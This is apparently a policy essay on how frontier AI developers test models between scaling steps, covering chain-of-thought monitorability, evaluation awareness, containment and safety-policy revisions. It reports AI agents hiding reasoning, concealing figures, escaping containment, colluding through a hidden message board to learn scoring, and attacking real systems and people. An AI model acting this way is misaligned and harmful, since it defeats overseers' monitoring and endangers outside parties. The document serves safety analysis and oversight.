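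OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied the whole process from pretraining onward, using two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how much a model can do without written reasoning, because a monitor can't read reasoning that isn't written down. The second is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can control its chain of thought in this way might also be able to hide its intentions.

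Lower perplexity in the pretrained model and some changes in architecture increased the model's ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

This complicates staged scaling, because every step is supposed to lower the loss. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and urges all frontier companies to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can do without written reasoning. A developer can at least include this ability in the written forecast for each step. Pachocki has gone further and suggested making better monitoring a condition for continued scaling.

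Controllability has been less predictable. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models were poor at controlling their chains of thought, and that controllability rose with model size but fell with post-training. Astra's controllability, however, rose during reinforcement learning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one test, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought, as instructed, and still answered a history question correctly.

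OpenAI does not know why this happened. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular chains of thought to any significant degree, and that architectural changes did not cause it. A developer extrapolating from the March results would have expected the opposite, which is a good reason to measure controllability at several checkpoints in each new run.

Astra's chains of thought were also less informative than Sol's when nobody asked it to hide anything, mostly because they were shorter and more often empty. The gap narrowed when the chains were longer, but on some tests Astra's reasoning still left out what influenced its answer. A monitor given only Astra's actions did better than it had with Sol. Part of that gain is misleading, because on one test Astra tried to conceal the same confidential figures as Sol but did so more clumsily.

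AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It avoids training the model against a monitor, since doing that might teach the model to fool the monitor. The method has not yet been shown to work on a frontier model whose monitorability fell as a side effect of scaling.

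Developers can also damage monitorability by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had mistakenly let graders score the chain of thought while training several models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Developers should check for this mistake at every step, because preventing it is much easier than ruling out its effects afterwards.

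### What a clean result still shows

A model that misbehaves through carelessness or misunderstanding will usually do so in tests too, so a clean result is good evidence against that kind of problem. It also shows that the model behaves well when it suspects someone is watching, which is somewhat useful if the developer also monitors real use. But a clean result is weak evidence that the model wouldn't misbehave when it expected to get away with it.

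As with Anthropic's check of 1,000 transcripts, finding no misbehaviour in 1,000 tests suggests a true rate below 0.3 percent, but only if the model took every test for real use. If it recognised 950 of them as tests, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves unobserved, and the upper limit rises to about 6 percent. The limit could be higher still, because the developer doesn't know how many tests the model recognised without mentioning it.

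Apollo Research was similarly cautious about Astra. It did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction, because evaluation awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for testing.

Several checks can make a clean result more informative:

- **Start from real work.** OpenAI took real coding conversations from its own staff and had Astra write the next turn, with another model simulating the tools. A judge model that saw the real and simulated versions side by side picked the simulated one as real 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.
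- **Separate the results by awareness.** Astra had 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all these tasks. Where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, it had about 57 percent fewer. The improvement therefore does not depend on the cases where Astra openly suspected a test, although unspoken suspicion could still have contributed.
- **Suppress the awareness.** Singh and Chaudhary removed clues from prompts and altered the models' internal activity at the same time. On 200 prompts that had triggered strong awareness, this changed the models' behaviour 70.6 percent of the time on average. If misbehaviour rises under such treatment, the original result was probably too good. The developer should also try random alterations of the same size, in case any disturbance has that effect.
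- **Instruct the model to misbehave and hide it.** This tests the monitors without relying on the model's good intentions. When OpenAI asked Astra to commit sabotage secretly, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions missed almost nothing. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed more, and OpenAI's regular system sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alarm.
- **Ask follow-up questions.** *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor does better when testers question the model afterwards and show the monitor the new reasoning as well.

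None of these checks can fully rule out that a model is hiding its awareness and intentions from all of them, but they make this less likely, especially if they depend on different evidence. A probe and a chain-of-thought monitor are unlikely to miss all the same things, while two monitors reading the same chain of thought may well do so.

A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one, but evaluation awareness complicates it too. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nothing was real. AISI was reluctant to take much comfort from this, because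 models in earlier incidents had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before attacking real targets.

### When testing itself does harm

A test of dangerous abilities often combines a powerful model, weakened safeguards, useful tools and a strong push to succeed. If containment fails, the developer has created the situation it wanted to prevent.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites the break-in as evidence that some of the highest-risk behaviour can emerge during testing before release.

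METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another were communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That resembles the reward-seeking in the o3 checkpoints, though the o3 study used a different model and much milder tasks.

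Containment gets harder as the number of agents grows. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1 percent chance of getting out, the chance of at least one getting out would be about 70 percent. Communication between agents makes containment harder still, because one that finds a way out can tell the others.

The same month, in a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, so it's unclear how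 much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in with stricter controls on both training and evaluation. When it then realised that Astra might reach its highest level of cyber risk, it went further:

- It encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted who could use them.
- It isolated the systems for developing and running the model more strictly.
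- It began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, including during training runs and evaluations. The system alerts people who can stop the work.
- It required Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use, and restricted that use at first.
- It paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules.

For a staged process, the most important requirement is to pass alignment tests first, because it changes the order of work. A checkpoint has to behave acceptably in a closed setting before it gets powerful tools, even for another test.

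AISI's later test of Astra was also much more tightly contained. Other language models simulated every tool, and Astra could not reach any real network, outside system or software project. This protects bystanders, but Astra sometimes detected errors in the simulation, so tighter containment can make a test less convincing. Isolated copies of real systems may be a better compromise, though they take more work to build.

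Safety should take priority over realism when the two conflict, because a developer can repeat an unconvincing test with a better simulation but can't undo an attack on someone else's systems. Before each round of testing, the developer should keep the scoring code on separate systems, rehearse shutting down every agent at once, and have someone outside the test team try to defeat the containment.

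## Deciding whether to take the next step

Once the tests are done, the developer has five main options. It can combine some of them, for example by restricting the current model's use while training a replacement.

| Decision | When it fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Results match the forecast, and no dangerous ability is likely to cross its threshold before the next test | Scores that stay below the threshold with the safety margin applied; signs that testers brought out what the model can do; acceptable behaviour, including in tests the model did not seem to recognise |
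| Continue with stronger security | A dangerous ability is near or past its threshold, but the model behaves acceptably | Safeguards that are already running, and that people outside the team that built them have tried and failed to defeat |
| Retrain | The model misbehaves, or its reasoning has become much harder to monitor | A likely cause in the training; good results from the new model on tests that played no part in designing the fix |
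| Restrict use | The model is acceptable in a closed setting, but not with powerful tools or in the hands of the public | Tests showing that the restrictions hold against both the model and its users |
| Halt | Containment failed, a large forecast miss has no explanation, or the necessary safeguards do not exist | Reasonable suspicion |

Halting needs the least evidence because it is the easiest decision to reverse. A developer that halts by mistake loses some weeks, but continuing by mistake may create a model that somebody steals or that attacks outside systems.

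A simple decision rule is to take the most restrictive option that any single result warrants. Averaging the results would be a mistake, because a low score in biology does not offset a model breaking out of its test environment. Restricting the current model's use does not by itself justify training a larger one, which may get around the same restrictions.

### Fixing the response in advance

Almost any threshold looks debatable once a model has crossed it. Someone will argue that the test was unrealistic, or that the model barely crossed the threshold. Some of these objections will be correct, but people rarely look as hard for flaws in a result that lets them continue. The developer should therefore write down the threshold and the response before training starts. Many safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that waits for the results before planning its response will face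 a long halt.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The new versions may well be better, but when a threshold changes while models are approaching it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer has improved it or loosened it so the next model won't cross it. Developers could make this easier to judge by publishing the current model's results under both versions and applying any looser threshold only from the next step.

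The response should also have a default for cases of doubt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for alarms during training and testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

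### Who should decide

The people who trained the model know it best, but they also have the most to lose from a halt. They should present the evidence, and people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the training schedule should make the decision.

It makes sense to let any one of several people halt the programme and to require all of them to agree before it continues. This will cause some unnecessary halts. If three people each halt wrongly at 5 percent of steps, independently, at least one will do so at about 14 percent of steps. That is tolerable if someone reviews each halt quickly. One of the three could come from outside the company, in line with METR's template, which requires outside approval of the safety case before each scale-up.

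### Ambiguous results

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

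If the standard error is 0.2, an estimated speed-up 0.03 below the threshold of 2 leaves about a 44 percent chance that the true speed-up is at least 2. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 2, the developer would need an estimate of 1.67 or less. A good general rule is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the top of the plausible range is below it. This rule also gives the developer a reason to measure more precisely, because halving the standard error to 0.1 raises the highest acceptable estimate to 1.84.

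Tests sometimes cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities. METR (2026) found this when it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. METR relied instead on past trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

That judgement was reasonable for one model, but in a staged process the tests are supposed to check whether the trend still holds, and they can't do this if the trend is also the main evidence. A developer in this position should record the result as missing, then either build harder tests or take a much smaller step.

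Repeating an ambiguous test is fine if the developer counts every attempt. Suppose a model is over the threshold but has a 20 percent chance of scoring below it on any one test. If the developer allows three attempts and accepts the most reassuring result, the model passes 49 percent of the time. The developer should instead decide in advance how many repeats to run, pool the results, and treat the threshold as crossed until the repeats are finished.

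### How repeated testing misses the same danger

Suppose one round of testing catches a dangerous ability 70 percent of the time. If each round's errors are independent of the others, the chance that three rounds all miss the ability is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027,$$

or 2.7 percent. Now suppose that in 20 percent of cases the method is blind to the danger, perhaps because no test covers it, and that it catches the danger 87.5 percent of the time in the rest. One round still catches 0.8 × 0.875, or 70 percent. But the chance that $n$ rounds all miss it is

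$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^n.$$

| Rounds | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if the method is blind in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Repeating the red-teaming helps only against errors that are independent from one round to the next. If the rounds can share a blind spot, three rounds miss the danger about 20 percent of the time, and further rounds make almost no difference.

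The blind spot can change the decision. Suppose the developer initially gave the model a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the tests never raise false alarms. After three clean rounds, that chance falls to 0.3 percent if errors are independent, but only to 2.2 percent with the blind spot. If a halt would remove the danger, halting is worthwhile in the first case when the harm would be at least 330 times as bad as the delay, and in the second when it would be at least 46 times as bad.

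Using a different method in the third round helps far more than repeating the first method. If the new method also catches 70 percent of dangers, and its errors are independent of the first method's, the overall chance of a miss falls from 20.2 to 6.4 percent.

A developer can estimate its blind spots by planting known problems in test models and asking a team that doesn't know about them to look for problems. Suppose the team finds 14 of 20. The developer then asks the team to search again, without saying what it missed. If the team's misses in the two searches are independent, it should find about four of the remaining six. With the blind spot described above, it should find fewer than two. Twenty problems are too few for a precise estimate, and planted problems may be easier to find than real ones, but even a rough estimate is useful.

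Anthropic found a blind spot of this kind in 2026. In July it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which repeating the July search on the original transcripts would not have found.

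Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is much stronger evidence, although Claude may have blind spots when reviewing its own behaviour.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

In Anthropic's study of biological weapons planning, people with Claude Opus 4 scored far higher than people with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed its threshold for stricter protection. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though the study did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with stronger security against theft of its parameters and with automated filters for requests about chemical, biological,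 radiological and nuclear weapons. The company kept the option of relaxing these measures if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic did not pause, and it could act on an ambiguous result without delay because it had prepared the safeguards in advance. But the decision was about security and release, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would have stopped training if the safeguards had not been ready.

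### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure systems first.

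OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to get evidence from training and testing smaller models first. In a separate statement, it said it had not paused all research, training or products.

Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer after its own incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Because the alignment problems were in the models, better containment alone would not have removed them.

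On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to look up information reached a public chatbot on the open internet by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alarm, the run stopped about two hours late. A halt rule depends on a working shutdown mechanism, so developers should test that mechanism on real training runs before they need it.

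On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The same day, it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. Some news reports linked the pause to those incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the agent's internet access as the reason for the pause.

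Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, which would mean it began on the day of the incident, five days before the announcement.

OpenAI did not restart the affected run, in which the agent had escaped even though the reward system already penalised such escapes. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI planned to replace the run with a new one that included more alignment work. The company therefore chose to retrain as well as briefly halt, although it considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

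Before resuming training, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This left OpenAI to decide for itself when it was confident enough, and it did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed.

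A developer could set a more exact condition by having two teams search for flaws separately. Suppose one finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about 4 still to be found. This estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to find, so it is better used as a reason to keep looking than as proof that the system is ready.

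### What evaluators with staff-like access add

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a one-month pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Starting in October, Anthropic went further by giving a six-member METR team access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions.

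Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators with deep access can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

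Evaluators inside the company can follow up on surprises, ask for records they weren't offered, and compare public statements with private ones. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to Reuters.

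METR's recent work shows how much the terms can vary:

| Work | What METR could use | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, their reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but did neither |
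| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

More access does not necessarily mean that the public learns more. The November assessment had the most access of the three, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would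 detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The "low risk" finding is much less reassuring than it sounds for a developer deciding whether to scale up. An argument based on limited abilities gets weaker with every step, because each step is meant to make the model more capable. Anthropic would need better evidence about alignment or safeguards to make the same claim about a much stronger model. Its report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

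Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

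The objection about authority is correct. METR can tell the public that a decision was poor, but it can't stop a training run, so some proposals would require embedded evaluators by law. The objection about independence is harder to assess. METR has published criticisms that Anthropic would surely have preferred to avoid, but outsiders can't know whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher. Several evaluators with different funding and methods would help, for the same reason that a second testing method does.

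Evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. Until the methods improve, it will be much easier for embedded evaluators to verify whether a developer followed its own rules than whether those rules were sufficient.

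### Pressure to continue

Suppose a developer has spent $900 million on a $1 billion training run when a worrying result arrives. The $900 million is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision. But the remaining $100 million would buy a finished model that may be worth far more, so continuing looks like a bargain. Unlike an appeal to sunk costs, this argument isn't a fallacy, which makes it more dangerous. It is much easier to hold a run before it starts than to abandon it near the end, which is another reason to test smaller models first.

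**Budgeting for safeguards.** OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation used by the work it monitors. A developer that doesn't budget for safeguards from the start will be tempted to treat them as optional.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic diverged on safety in August, as both prepared for expected stock market listings. Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused some training itself.

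A short pause lets rivals gain less than people may fear. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rival that keeps working gains about 7 percent during an 11-day pause, and even at hundredfold growth it gains only about 15 percent. By comparison, a fourfold step is an increase of 300 percent. Long or frequent pauses would let rivals gain more, and one company may reasonably doubt that it can take many of them alone without falling too far behind.

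Governments can add to this pressure. After OpenAI announced its September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead, as Condon reports.

**Deadlines.** Customers and investors often know about a planned release before testing has finished. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), from a French technology site, points out that OpenAI released a model rated critical for cybersecurity four days after announcing the September pause. The two decisions may have been consistent, because the pause covered internal work and the released model was finished and had its own safeguards. But they show that a pause in training may not slow public releases.

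A developer can reduce the pressure to continue by not announcing a release date until the tests are finished and by including time for at least one halt in every schedule. If the schedule includes four weeks for a halt and no halt occurs, the team finishes early. Without that time, people who want to stop have to justify delaying the schedule as well as show that the evidence supports stopping.

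## What developers have promised and what they have done

A developer can protect itself from some of this pressure by publishing its rules before it needs them. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

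These policies began as voluntary promises, and the companies that made them can change them. To judge a developer's record, an outsider has to check whether the company followed its rules and whether it changed them when they became inconvenient.

### The 2023 dispute

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers state which model abilities they can handle with their current protections. If a model went beyond those abilities, the developer would stop scaling or deploying until the protections improved.

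Supporters saw this as a conditional pause. That October, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that people who wanted an immediate pause rarely explained what would end it. A scaling policy specifies what starts a pause and what has to happen before work resumes, and governments could later turn it into law. Paul Christiano, who founded METR's parent organisation, thought voluntary policies were not enough alone but would reduce risk and make good regulation more likely. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the writing of the third version of Anthropic's policy, hoped such policies would appeal to people who did not think current models were dangerous. He also worried that companies would use them to argue against regulation.

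Critics thought that was the most likely outcome. Simeon Campos, of the French non-profit SaferAI, argued that other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate whether they are below that level. Anthropic had named abilities that would trigger safeguards, but had not said what probability of disaster it would accept. Campos also objected to the phrase "responsible scaling" because it assumes that scaling can continue responsibly. The campaign group Control AI argued that the policies let companies keep scaling by default and gave governments an excuse to delay binding limits.

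The two sides disagreed mainly about what happens when the evidence is unclear and who can change the rules. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that the company had to show that a model lacked the dangerous abilities or else treat the model as if it had them, which was a good answer to the problem of unclear evidence. Anthropic had no comparable answer on changing the rules, because its own board could approve any revision.

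### How the testing intervals changed

Anthropic's first policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required new tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning. In May 2024 Anthropic was applying both rules to its tests of cyberattack, weapons and autonomy capabilities.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger and extended the time limit to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a quick initial assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if it had four times the effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic then aimed to finish the full tests within about a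 month. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the next increase to less than fourfold until stronger safeguards were ready.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the fourfold trigger, and none of its four amendments has restored it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that one in internal use may pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

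Anthropic now decides what "significantly" means, without a number that an outsider could check. The Risk Reports also cover only models already in use, either publicly or inside the company, so they exclude unused checkpoints, however large the increase in scale. Anthropic may well keep testing partly trained models, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, but these rules no longer require it.

If effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, the old rule would trigger full tests every 3.6 months. The new rule allows six months between reports, during which effective compute would grow tenfold.

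OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also dropped their numerical thresholds for when to test. In December 2023, OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 version has no such figure and ties testing mainly to planned releases and large gains in ability. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its 2025 versions promise regular testing without fixed numbers.

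The South Korean internet company Naver published a similar rule in June 2024, with tests every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, defines its thresholds by the harm a model could enable and has no compute trigger.

| Policy and date | What triggers tests or a new analysis | Longest interval | Response to a serious result | Promise to halt training |
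|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, including during training | 3 months | Stronger security and limits on misuse | Yes, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute | 6 months | The same, or interim measures that are equally protective | Yes, but Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival ignored similar ones |
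| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery of a significantly riskier internal one | 6 months between Risk Reports | Company plans for each threshold, with stronger measures recommended to the whole industry | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI draft, December 2023 | More than twofold effective compute, or a major breakthrough | None | No release above "medium" risk | Yes, above "high" risk |
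| OpenAI, April 2025 | Planned releases and large gains in ability | None | Safeguards before release at "high" | Yes, at "critical", until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning | A plan for security and release | A hold was one option; more precise tests were another |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests, with no fixed figure | None | Review of a safety case before release | No general promise |
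| Meta, February 2025 | No compute trigger | None | No release at "high" risk | Yes, at "critical" risk |
| Naver, June 2024 | Sixfold performance | 3 months | Limited access, or no release until the risk is lower | No |

### Why companies loosened the rules

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to run tests frequently when they could have been improving them. The argument is reasonable for expensive tests, such as studies with human participants, but weaker for automated tests.

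The 2024 revision also removed two specific rules, one that set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation and one that required a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to say exactly how large the margin should be. But uncertainty about the right margin is a reason to make it larger, and a margin without a number is easier to relax under pressure. Anthropic had written in May 2024 that clear commitments help "avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards".

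OpenAI explained that its models now improved quickly without major new training runs, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Compute is a poor measure of post-training, as the example of GPT-5 shows, but OpenAI could have solved this by adding a trigger for post-training and keeping the one for compute.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for version 3 that go well beyond testing. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

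Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later thresholds. For example, the research organisation RAND says that meeting a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Another argument for the change, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold. Admitting it could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

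These are serious arguments against promising to pause even if rivals do not. But testing a model is far less of a burden than halting work on it and gives rivals little advantage, so the arguments do not explain why Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger. Anthropic gave no separate reason for that change in its announcement of version 3.

### What happened to the promise to halt

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if one of its models needed stronger security than it could provide, the company would monitor any newer model during pretraining and pause once the newer model was at least as capable as the existing one. Training could resume after Anthropic had put the security in place and established that it was sufficient. If even temporary measures failed to secure the existing model, Anthropic would delete that model's parameters.

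The promise had an exception that few people seem to have noticed. Williams and Freund trace its history. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to act.

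Version 3 replaced the general promise with two narrower ones. Both concern "highly capable" models, the policy's term for those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
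- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay until it can.

Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close to the frontier, and Anthropic considered that situation likely enough to prepare for. A later amendment made explicit that the company may still pause voluntarily. It paused some training in the summer of 2026, but that pause followed security incidents, so it is not good evidence that Anthropic would stop because a model had become too capable.

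Semafor reports that one executive defended the change to TIME by arguing that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, since the promises may have been unwise to keep and still have misled the people who trusted them.

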